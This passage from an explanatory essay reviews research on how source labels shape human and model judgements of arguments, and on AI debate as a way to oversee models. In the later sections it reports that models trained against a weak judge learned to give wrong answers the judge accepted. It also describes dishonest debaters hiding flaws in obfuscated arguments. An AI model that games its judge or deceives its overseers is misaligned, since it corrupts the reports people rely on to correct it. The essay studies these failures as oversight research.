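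It isn't clear which part of the disclosure made the difference. The researchers had presented the chat to everyone as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so even people without the disclosure had a clue about its aim. Perhaps the disclosure mattered because it stated the aim explicitly, or perhaps people disliked learning that the chatbot had been told to hide it. If they disliked the secrecy, a campaign whose chatbot was open about its aim might lose less influence. People may also have reported smaller changes because they didn't want to look gullible. The simpler warning in *Just the Facts* had no detectable effect.

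Other evidence suggests that people respond to information about a model's slant. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was 28% less persuasive after participants read short messages implying that it favoured the party they opposed.

### What this means for Article 50

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of chatbots and similar systems to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results suggest that this requirement will do little to reduce the influence of a chatbot that everyone already knows is an AI.

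The rule may still be worthwhile. People may have a right to know whether they are talking to a machine, regardless of how knowing affects their opinions. A label could also tell them more in settings where the source is less obvious, such as a social media feed, which this experiment didn't test.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from another EU law, Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising. Under that law, political advertisements must state that they are political and name their sponsors. If advertisers use personal data to target people, they must also explain the main reasons someone is seeing the advertisement. The law doesn't cover AI chatbots, but a similar rule could make campaigns disclose what their chatbots are instructed to do. Campaigns could lie, so the researchers argue that disclosures should be binding and that auditors should be able to check them.

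Under such a rule, a health agency with an accurate chatbot might lose half of its influence, just like a campaign with a misleading one. The experiment shows that people resist more when they know a chatbot's aim, but it doesn't show whether they resist bad arguments more than good ones.

### When the human label misleads

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) studied how labels affect people's ability to tell good reasoning from bad. They gave 505 people in the United States a brief introduction to logical fallacies, then asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a slippery slope or an appeal to nature. People had written all of the comments with AI assistance, but the researchers told different groups different things about the author.

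| Stated author | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

Participants scored sound comments about the same under every label, but they scored fallacious ones almost a point higher when they thought a human had written them, with or without help from AI. The human label made people too generous to bad arguments, since people who saw the AI label judged fallacies much as people who saw no label did. Without the no-label group, Nahar and colleagues might have concluded that people are prejudiced against machines.

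Participants may have assumed that unlabelled comments came from an AI, so that only the human label was new information to them. But that wouldn't justify the higher ratings, because the strength of a slippery slope argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

One explanation is that people read human authors more charitably. They may assume that a person had good reasons and didn't write them all down, but not assume the same of a machine. This is sometimes fair. An appeal to authority, for example, is better evidence if the writer has reported the expert's view correctly, and readers may trust a person more to do that. But readers learn so little about a writer's reliability from the label "human" that it can't justify most of the difference. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people relied on the label instead of thinking carefully. Those who saw either of the human labels took about 25 minutes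 on average, three minutes less than the others, and were just as confident in their answers.

The effect is surprisingly large, about six times the drop in perceived accuracy in the British survey, so I want another team to replicate it. Participants knew to look for fallacies, which probably made them more critical than usual, and they saw more fallacies than most people would in ordinary comments.

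Nahar and colleagues gave the same task to three language models that newer versions have since replaced. The average gap between sound and fallacious comments was about 1.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.7 for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap was bigger for people who saw no label than for any of the models. The models had more trouble with appeals to nature and tradition, and people with hasty generalisations, so people and models might catch some of each other's mistakes.

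No difference between any two labels was statistically significant for any model, and the researchers conclude that the models were largely unaffected by the source. This may slightly understate the effect, because all three models rated sound comments 0.2 to 0.3 points lower when they were labelled as AI-written than when they were unlabelled. These differences could be due to chance, but they are larger than the 0.16-point drop among British readers.

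### Why ratings and beliefs come apart

People's ratings of a text's accuracy may partly reflect what they think of its author. In the headline experiments, people's trust in the AI reporter fell much more than their belief in the headlines. Someone who dislikes machine-written news can take a fraction of a point off its accuracy score without reconsidering anything they learned from it.

People's opinions about a policy also depend on much more than one article. A reader who has supported a basic income for years can rationally keep supporting it after deciding that an article about it is less accurate than it looked, if the article wasn't the reason for their support. It is less rational for a reader who was persuaded by the article to keep the new opinion after losing confidence in the article's facts.

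Some of the apparent difference between the label's effects on ratings and on persuasion may come from sample sizes. The label in the British survey lowered perceived accuracy by about 4% of the scale. If an AI label also reduced persuasion by 4%, the 9.74-point effect of the policy messages would fall by only 0.4 points. Gallegos and colleagues planned for 1,500 participants to detect a difference of 3 points. Detecting a difference of 0.4 points with the same reliability would take more than 80,000. In experiments that find lower ratings but no loss of persuasion, the label may therefore have reduced both by a similarly small amount, with only the ratings measure sensitive enough to detect it.

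The studies with the largest penalties, which used the dialogues and emails, also differed in asking participants to predict how a fictional character would react. People may expect an AI label to put others off more than it does.

### Outside the laboratory

All of these experiments were short, and most required people to pay attention to the message. People who receive a chatbot's message from a real campaign can ignore it, and an intent disclosure might make them more likely to, which would reduce the campaign's influence by more than half. But people who see the same warning every day may stop reading it. Even in the experiment, only 79% of those who saw the intent disclosure remembered it correctly afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested only one model with one style of persuasion, on policies where they expected it to work.

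Labels could also change how people treat unlabelled text. If honest senders always label machine-written text, readers may start to assume that unlabelled text comes from a human. Wang and colleagues mention the risk that people will then trust inaccurate unlabelled content too much. The results for the human label suggest that readers might also overlook fallacies in unlabelled text, and a dishonest sender could take advantage of this by leaving the label off.

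## How language models judge arguments when told the source

Many readers who see a text's source are now language models. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a researcher who builds a model judge to score the writing in discussion responses from 1 to 5, because there are too many to grade by hand. According to *Identity-cued scoring asymmetry in LLM verification of realist CMO extraction* (Søfteland, Kvernebo and Bhatti-Søfteland), people who review research evidence increasingly use one model to check what another has extracted. AI developers also want models to supervise other models, for instance by judging debates between them. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that judges trained to have different characters gave different scores to identical stories, but favoured stories from their own character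 or model family only slightly.

A language model that takes marks off for certain sources does so in every pile of essays it grades, so its bias works like a policy that nobody wrote down or agreed to. A biased human grader affects one pile, and the next grader may have the opposite bias.

### The same statement from another country

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 short statements on 24 topics, such as lockdowns, healthcare and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated how much it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. The statement either had no stated author or was attributed to one of nine sources: "a person", a person from France, China or the United States, an unnamed language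 model, or one of the four models by name.

Average agreement was above 90% when no author was given. Naming "a person from China" as the author lowered it for all four models. Deepseek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest drop, about 6 points over all topics and 24 points on international relations. On that topic, agreement fell by 14 points for Grok 2, 4.5 points for Mistral and less than 3 points for o3-mini, though Mistral's drop could be due to chance.

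Deepseek Reasoner's agreement with a statement in favour of recognising Taiwan as a sovereign state was 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". The model's reasoning was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle, which treats Taiwan as part of China. Grok 2's agreement with a statement supporting universal, publicly funded healthcare also fell, from 95% to 0%, when the author came from the United States, because the statement didn't match the American system.

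Germani and Spitale suggest that a model infers what the author's government thinks and judges the statement from that point of view, rather than disliking Chinese people. Their results on the war in Gaza fit this explanation better than general hostility, since Deepseek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements on that topic when the author was Chinese. The individual cases are extreme, and most topics showed much smaller effects. Still, giving the author's word less weight can't account for a fall in agreement from 85% to 0%. Even if the author's word deserves no weight at all, the case for recognising Taiwan is as good as it was when "a person" made it.

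Machine authorship mattered far less. Attributing a text to an unnamed language model, rather than giving no author, lowered agreement by 0.85 points for Mistral and by less for Deepseek Reasoner and Grok 2, but raised it by 0.6 points for o3-mini. Nahar and colleagues similarly found that models rated fallacies fairly steadily across AI and human labels. The views a model associates with an author seem to matter more than whether the author is a machine.

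### Crossing two texts with two sources

If a model scores an argument badly under a certain name, it may score that source's arguments badly in general, or it may be responding to a mismatch between that particular argument and the source. Testing one text under many names can't distinguish between these explanations.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) reports *The Argument and the Letterhead*, a study of how language models rate arguments when told the source. Loi preregistered the study, publishing the plan before collecting the data. It used six texts, two opposing arguments on each of three topics: American AI policy, Swiss nuclear energy and Germany's "debt brake", a constitutional limit on government borrowing. Five chat models and a specialised evaluator called Jev produced 2,976 usable ratings between 0 and 1. Each request showed a model one text under one name, so it couldn't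 compare its answer with earlier ones.

The study's main example comes from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. The two sources are the anti-war organisation CODEPINK and the student group College Republicans.

| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | +0.28 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | −0.02 |

The difference between the names depended on the text by about 0.30, an amount called the interaction. If Sol only preferred College Republicans, that name would have added about the same amount to both arguments, and if the national-security text were only worse, it would have lost about the same amount under both names. Even together, these two explanations can't account for the interaction.

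This reasoning assumes that a preference adds the same number of points anywhere on the scale, but it might add fewer near the top. Suppose instead that we treat the scores as probabilities and the preference multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. The factor that takes 0.359 to 0.639 would have raised the civil-rights argument from 0.742 to about 0.90, but its score fell slightly. Sol could still have a general preference that doesn't show up in that score if it rarely gives scores above about 0.75.

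Other comparisons make it less likely that the result is specific to these two texts. Loi treats an interaction above 0.05 as noticeable, and Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each had at least one that large on both the German and Swiss topics. GPT-4o and Jev stayed below 0.05 on every pair they judged, though this doesn't prove that they ignore sources.

The study included no ratings without a source, so it can't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the national-security score or the College Republicans' name raised it. The organisations differ in fame, expertise and general credibility as well as in their expected positions, and the study didn't vary these separately. A mismatch between source and argument is the most plausible explanation of the main cases, but a simple penalty for switching sides doesn't explain every result. Loi had placed the far-right party AfD and the Junge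 Liberale, a liberal youth organisation, on the same side of the debt-brake debate, yet Sonnet 4.5's ratings still showed an asymmetry between them.

Loi also read the models' written evaluations, but only for five pairs chosen after the data were collected. A model's explanation also may not reflect what produced its score. In the CODEPINK case, the evaluation included doubts about whether the group had made the argument. Those doubts were reasonable, because the same words appeared under two names, so at least one attribution had to be false.

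### Two norms for a model that judges

Before the preregistered study, Loi ran an exploratory audit of 26 conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o rated the same argument attributed to a series of names. The ratings didn't change in eight of them. At the end of one of those eight, Claude wrote that an argument's strength should depend on its reasoning and evidence "rather than who is making it". After a conversation in which its ratings had varied by 0.40, Claude called the exercise a reminder of "how important it is to consider the source". Either policy could be sensible, but Claude gave no criteria for when to apply each.

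Under the first policy, which Loi calls Platonic, a model judges every argument without regard to its source. The strongest case for this policy is grading. In *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), two teachers scored students' essays on qualities such as logic and evidence without knowing who had written them, which experimental group the writer was in, or whether an essay was a first or final draft. A teacher who knew that an essay was the final draft might have expected improvement and scored it higher for that reason. The teachers didn't need any of this information to judge how good the essays were. The policy also treats unknown and famous authors equally, and it is easy to audit by changing the author's name and checking whether the score changes.

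A model told to ignore an argument's source may still be influenced by it if the source is visible. *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026) used three models to score environmental positions in the 2024 EU elections. The researchers instructed the models not to use party identity, but named the party in a header above each batch of sentences. They plan to repeat the test without the header.

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave open models multiple-choice questions with a note that a professor, a friend or a dog favoured a certain answer. On average, the note multiplied the odds of that answer by a roughly constant factor, as evidence with a fixed likelihood ratio would. The shift persisted when the researchers described the source as inaccurate or warned the models not to trust it, although a source that is no better than guessing should leave the odds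 unchanged. Hiding the source's name may not prevent such effects, since *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that leading models can identify a text's human or AI author.

Loi prefers the second policy, called Liberal in a constitutional rather than a political sense. It lets a model consider sources as long as it follows explicit norms and applies them evenly to all sides. The best case for it is that most of what models read contains claims they can't check, so a model that ignored the source would throw away evidence.

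Loi considers a policy acceptable if people who want to reason together could not reasonably reject it. A policy of trusting whistleblowers from industry but not from campaign groups would fail this test, because the campaigners could fairly object. Loi doubts that designers can list the right rules for every case in advance, so the model should be able to explain how it weighed a source and change its approach when someone gives it a good reason.

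### When people argue against their own interest

Suppose the message in favour of drug imports comes from an association of American drug makers, whose members would lose sales. A source-blind model would correctly give its reasoning the same score as if a patients' group had sent it, because the gap between pharmacy prices and patients' bills is still there. But a model that also ignored the source when estimating whether imports would work would miss evidence, because the association supported imports despite having a strong reason not to.

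Economists call an act a costly signal when it is believable because the sender gives something up to do it. The table shows how much such a signal could change the confidence of a reader who starts at 50%, counting only the fact that this source sent the message.

| Who appears to send the message | Chance of the message if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
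| Patients' group that campaigns for imports | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 54% |
| Drug makers, at a real cost | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 | 91% |
| Drug makers, but it may be a forgery | 0.15 | 0.06 | 2.5 | 71% |
| Drug makers, as a tactic | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 56% |

The third row adds a 5% chance that someone else publishes the message under the association's name, whether or not the claim is true. This small risk removes much of the signal's value because genuine messages of this kind are also rare.

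The last row covers concessions that help the speaker. Loi cites the psychologist Robert Cialdini's advice to admit a weakness before presenting one's strengths, so that the audience thinks the speaker is honest. The association might concede that Canadian pills are cheaper, which most people already believe, to gain trust for its next claim that imports would cause shortages. Loi points out that a concession can serve the speaker and still be good evidence. Its strength as evidence depends on how much less likely the association would have been to make the concession if it were false.

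The speaker also has to be in a position to know. A Chinese citizen who publicly supports Taiwan's independence may be taking a serious risk, which is a good reason to think they are sincere, but their sincerity is weak evidence about whether other countries should recognise Taiwan. It certainly gives a model no reason to lower its agreement to 0%. Loi adds that a model should predict a source's position from documented commitments, not stereotypes; nationality alone is not a documented commitment.

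In two conversations from the audit, Claude Sonnet 4 was inconsistent in how it treated politicians who had apparently departed from their side's position. Its score for an argument to reform the debt brake rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when the argument was attributed to Christian Lindner, a former finance minister with strict views on spending. The model reasoned that the economic problems must be severe to overcome Lindner's ideology. But its score for an argument to keep the brake fell from 0.65 to 0.60 when the argument was attributed to Saskia Esken, co-chair of the centre-left SPD, because the position seemed inconsistent with her party's usual stance.

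This is weak evidence of bias, since each conversation included several ratings in a row. The two sources that came after Lindner also scored above 0.70, so Claude may have rated more generously as the conversation went on. But the pair exposes a difficulty for the Liberal norm. A model that can treat one surprising statement as a costly signal and the next as implausible can justify any score. To apply the norm evenly, it would need to specify what counts as evidence of cost or authenticity and use the same standard for both politicians.

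### Doubts about who said it

Loi proposes that models judge three things separately: how good the argument's reasoning and evidence are, how credible the source is on the subject, and how likely it is that the source really made the argument. Under this rule, Sol could rate CODEPINK as unlikely to have written the national-security text, but it couldn't lower its score for the text's reasoning for that reason.

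For the steps of an argument, the rule is right, since a fake letterhead can't change whether they follow. (A name can change what a text means, as when a reader recognises satire, but then the model is judging a different argument and should say so.)

Premises are harder to judge apart from their source. If the drug makers' message cites their own sales records, a fake letterhead takes away the reader's main reason to believe the figures. Someone who forges a letterhead may well have invented the survey too. Doubts about authorship can therefore justify lower confidence in particular premises, and so in the conclusion. Loi's proposal allows for this if the model makes the connection explicit. Claude's stated reason for marking down the argument under Esken's name was that the position didn't fit the party. It didn't identify any premise that depended on Esken's word.

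The scores are hard to interpret partly because the experiments asked for one number for an argument's "strength", which could mean how well it is reasoned or how far it should change someone's belief. If 0.639 was the right score for the text's reasoning, Sol's 0.359 for the same words under CODEPINK's name is hard to defend. The difference might be partly justified if the score measured how much to believe the text and the text relied on facts that readers would have to take on the source's word.

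Asking for separate scores is practical. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) asks model judges which of two arguments is better on logic, on rhetoric and on how reasonably it helps to settle the issue. Whether an argument makes its author seem credible counts under rhetoric, so it needn't affect the verdict on logic. But the judges also give an overall verdict, and someone who reads only that can't tell how much the author's credibility contributed.

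Doubts about the source could also affect a model's logic score without the model mentioning them. Loi's crossed design can test for this. If a model follows the rule, its score for a text's reasoning should stay the same under every name, though its judgements of credibility and authenticity may change. A more direct safeguard is to have the model score the reasoning before it sees the name, then reveal the name and ask which premises now deserve more or less trust. The first step is enough for a teacher marking essays on their reasoning, but someone deciding whether to believe the drug makers needs both.

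## Judges in AI debate

Knowing who made an argument helps a judge only if some sources deserve more trust than others. In the debates that AI safety researchers study, two copies of the same model usually argue for opposite answers. The judge knows that a machine wrote both arguments and that one side may have been assigned a false answer to defend. Giving arguments less weight because a machine wrote them affects both sides equally, so it can't help the judge choose between them.

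### How debate and consultancy work

Training a model on people's ratings fails when people can't tell whether an answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having people judge an argument about the answer instead:

1. Two AI systems see the same question.
2. Each states its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
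5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so both learn to win.

Once training is over, developers can stop after the second step and use the answer without a debate.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate over where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The full case for each destination might involve hundreds of considerations, but the judge has to settle only the last disputed one.

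The same method can reduce a huge calculation to a single check. Suppose Alice gives a false count of the prime numbers below a billion. She must also split her total into a count for each half of that range, and at least one of those counts must be wrong too. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after about 30 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check without counting anything.

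Irving and colleagues base their hopes on the claim that in AI debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say experiments are needed to find out whether this is true in a given setting.

Most of those experiments compare debate with consultancy, a baseline from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In consultancy, a single AI system, the consultant, argues for an answer the researchers assign it, which is correct half the time. The judge can usually question the consultant before deciding. The setup imitates the worst case of ordinary training, in which a model has learned to persuade and the person rating it hears only its side.

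A judge in a consultancy knows more about the speaker's aim than most readers do. The judge knows that the consultant is trying to win and that its answer has a 50% chance of being false. But this is true of every consultant, so the judge still has to work out from what the consultant says whether its answer is true.

### What a second speaker adds

Suppose an argument for the true answer convinces the judge with probability $t$, and an argument for the false one with probability $f$. A judge who hears one consultant accepts its answer if convinced and otherwise picks the other answer. The judge is then right with probability $t$ when the consultant defends the truth and $1-f$ when it defends a falsehood. With sides assigned at random, the average is

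$$\frac{t + (1-f)}{2} = 0.5 + \frac{t-f}{2}$$

Now suppose two debaters give the same speeches and ignore each other. If only one of them convinces the judge, the judge picks that side. If both do, or neither does, the judge tosses a coin. Assuming that the two speeches succeed or fail independently, the judge is right with probability

$$t(1-f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[tf + (1-t)(1-f)\big] = 0.5 + \frac{t-f}{2}$$

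The two results are identical, so a second speaker who ignores the first adds nothing. The table shows what happens if $t$ is 0.9 and rebuttal cuts $f$ from 0.6 to 0.3.

| Who convinces the judge | No rebuttal | With rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Only the true side | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Only the false side | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Both | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Neither | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| **Chance that the judge is right** | **0.65** | **0.80** |

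In this model, debate can beat consultancy only by widening the gap between $t$ and $f$. If the liar is just as good at rebuttal, so that $t$ falls to 0.6 while $f$ falls to 0.3, the judge is still right only 65% of the time. Accuracy also stays the same if the judge becomes warier of machines in general and so finds both sides less convincing by the same amount.

The model is too simple in one important way, because it treats every argument as either convincing or not. Real judges can often tell which of two convincing arguments is stronger, and then they don't need to toss a coin.

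### The first experiments with language models

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about short science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judges could read only the passages the debaters quoted. A program marked which quotes were genuine.

| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
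|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Under the formula, the gap between $t$ and $f$ for human judges was 0.56 with consultancy and 0.76 with debate. When the researchers selected more persuasive speeches, model judges became less accurate with consultants but more accurate with debaters. However, the debaters also gave the judges facts from a text the judges couldn't see, and the program, which few real disputes have, meant that nobody had to take a quote on trust.

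*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. But when the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline, since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. When they let the consultant choose its answer, the judge was equally convinced by right and wrong choices, so $t$ equalled $f$ and the judge's being convinced was no evidence that the answer was right. Wrong choices convinced judges less often when a second debater argued against them.

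Neither experiment separates the effect of rebuttal from the effect of hearing two sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) separates them, using the same kind of story questions. It includes a version called double consultancy, in which the judge reads speeches for both answers but the speakers never see each other's speeches.

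| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants separately, with the verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the improvement came without any rebuttal, as we should expect if judges can compare the strengths of arguments. Suppose a judge scores each argument, and the scores for true and false answers follow bell curves of the same width. A judge who is right 68% of the time about one argument would be right about 75% of the time by picking the higher of two independent scores. On these assumptions, rebuttal accounts for at most the last two points of the improvement. Verdicts were equally accurate in debates with only one round of speeches, where nobody could reply.

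The judge's accuracy still rose by 4 points as the debaters learned to win, whereas training consultants to persuade produced no such trend. The trained debaters also quoted almost twice as much of the story as they had before training. Having an opponent may therefore improve the speeches even if the judge learns little from the replies.

Whether the truth has an advantage may also depend on what the debaters believe. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their views on 145 contested questions, many of them moral dilemmas, and then had them debate. The models were more persuasive when they defended views they had expressed beforehand. This favours the truth when the models are right, but if both debaters share a mistake, the one assigned the false answer has the advantage.

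### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, tested whether debate can correct beliefs that judges already hold. The team wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or merely supported exploratory research. Each judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the judges began with a false belief about the wider topic, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

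| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate produced a statistically significant improvement for people, and consultancy produced no improvement. This is good news for human oversight, but the evidence is weaker than the total of 507 human participants suggests. They were split across five conditions, and the percentages imply that only about 90 are in the first row and 80 in the second. The debate group also happened to start well below 50%. If some of its members guessed both times, their accuracy would have drifted towards 50% even if they had learned nothing. The 9-point gap between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance in groups of this size.

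Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved and the small open model Gemma-3-4B got much worse, while Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Their model judges probably already knew most of the facts from training, whereas the judges in the story experiments could not have known what happened in the story.

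The researchers also tried several judges per debate. With human judges, a vote that gave more weight to confident judges worked best, raising the share of correct group decisions from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with other people afterwards did not affect accuracy.

Discussion could even mislead model judges. The researchers set up panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, giving some true starting beliefs about the topic and others false ones. Outvoted judges with true starting beliefs gave up the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while outvoted judges with false ones adopted it only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, outvoted judges gave up the correct answer 11.1% of the time and adopted it 27.8% of the time. Seven copies of one model are not independent judges, just as ten people who paste in the same chatbot's answers are not independent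 sources.

### Checking a critic's claims

When an AI critic says that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can work through the program with that input or just report that the critic found a fault. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that this choice was closely linked to whether debate helped.

One copy of a strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. Another copy, the critic, could agree or disagree. Neither copy was assigned a false answer to defend. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version had no critic. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. It also shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the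 problem themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from the critic, in points | Judge did its own working, no critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
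| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

In the top three rows, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to verify. In the bottom two, the critic was no better than the unaided judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic said, as if it were testimony. The gains in those two rows could be due to chance.

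A calculation shows why it matters that judges check critics' claims. Suppose half of all programs have a bug. One critic finds a real bug in 80% of the faulty programs and mistakenly reports one in 20% of the sound ones. A judge who checks the reports confirms 90% of the real bugs and wrongly accepts 10% of the false ones. A second critic tries to win by reporting a bug in every program, inventing one whenever it can't find any.

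| Critic | Judge takes its word | Judge checks the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a bug only when it believes there is one | 80% right | 85% right |
| Always reports a bug | 50% right | 82% right |

A judge who takes the critic's word does fairly well when the critic is sincere, but only about as well as chance when the critic argues just to win. A judge who checks the critic's claims loses only 3 points when the critic does this. Debate rewards winning, so a judge can't count on the critic to be sincere.

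The experiment doesn't show that checking caused the gains, because both conditions held in the top three rows and neither held in the other two. Elasky and colleagues describe their explanation as a hypothesis, since they tested only five pairings. The gain in the first row also fell to 7.3 points when they gave the judge simpler instructions.

Further rounds of argument added almost nothing. In the three successful pairings, judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who read the full debate 94–99% of the time. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't help either. This fits the simple model, because the critic has read the solution before it speaks, so its opening statement is already a rebuttal. The critic mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions, which lowered $f$. Anyone who wants one answer checked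 can therefore save money by asking for a single independent critique.

### Debate as training

All of these 2026 experiments used models that had finished training, although debate was originally proposed as a way to train models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate as a training method in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using rewards from a weaker Gemini model that judged whether each answer was right. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

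When the judge saw only the solution, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. Training had taught it to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, much as the shopping assistant had learned to please its users. When a critic attacked each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable much longer. The model's best accuracy with the critic was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model for matching the known answers.

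A gain of 2 points is small, but it matters more in practice that accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers who don't know the right answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training. With debate, a model can still learn to exploit its judge's biases, and Kenton and colleagues had to restrict what the critic could write to prevent this.

### Flaws that nobody can find

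In the example with prime numbers, Bob wins because he can tell which half of Alice's count is wrong. A critic who knows that a conclusion is false but can't locate the mistake is in a much weaker position. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that this happened when people debated physics questions under their rules. Dishonest debaters could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. The researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

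They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A standard test proves that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it is prime picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but if an honest debater could always tell which one, they could use that ability to find the factors. The honest debater can therefore say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test works.

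Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because the judge could see that finding factors is harder than following a proof. They were more worried by their physics debates, where they found no reliable way to tell dishonest arguments of this kind from honest ones. A debater constructs one by choosing a plausible claim that would support the false answer and has about a 50% chance of being false, then defending it with another such claim, and so on. The debater doesn't know which claims are false, so questioning the debater can't reveal them.

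Spot checks do little to help a judge assess a long argument that fails if any step is wrong. Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps and the judge, who starts out 50% confident that it is sound, checks 20 at random. If an unsound argument would have exactly one flawed step, the judge would have a 98% chance of missing it, so finding no flaw should raise the judge's confidence only to about 50.5%. If an unsound argument would have 100 flawed steps, the judge would miss them all only 12% of the time, and finding no flaw would justify 89% confidence. The value of a spot check therefore depends on how many mistakes it takes to make the argument fail, as well as on the argument's length.

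An honest debater can't rely on its expertise to persuade the judge. Outside a debate, an experienced physicist's word that an answer is wrong would be good evidence, even without an explanation. But when two copies of one model debate, both give the judge the same assurance, and the judge has no track record that favours either.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve this problem by changing the critic's task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how probable each one is, rather than having to find the false one. Alice must then pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that smaller claim until they reach something a person can judge.

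This way, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw in Alice's argument. If she has hidden a mistake so well that neither of them can find it, Bob can give many of her claims low probabilities, and Alice can't show that any of them is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, with not much more computing power than Alice, can always find probabilities that she can't tell from the truth. An honest Bob therefore wins on average against a dishonest Alice, even when her argument is obfuscated.

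One example is a large change to software. A reviewer may be unable to find a bug but can often guess which parts are likely to contain one. Alice then has to supply enough tests to show that the whole program probably works, even if Bob has doubts about each test.

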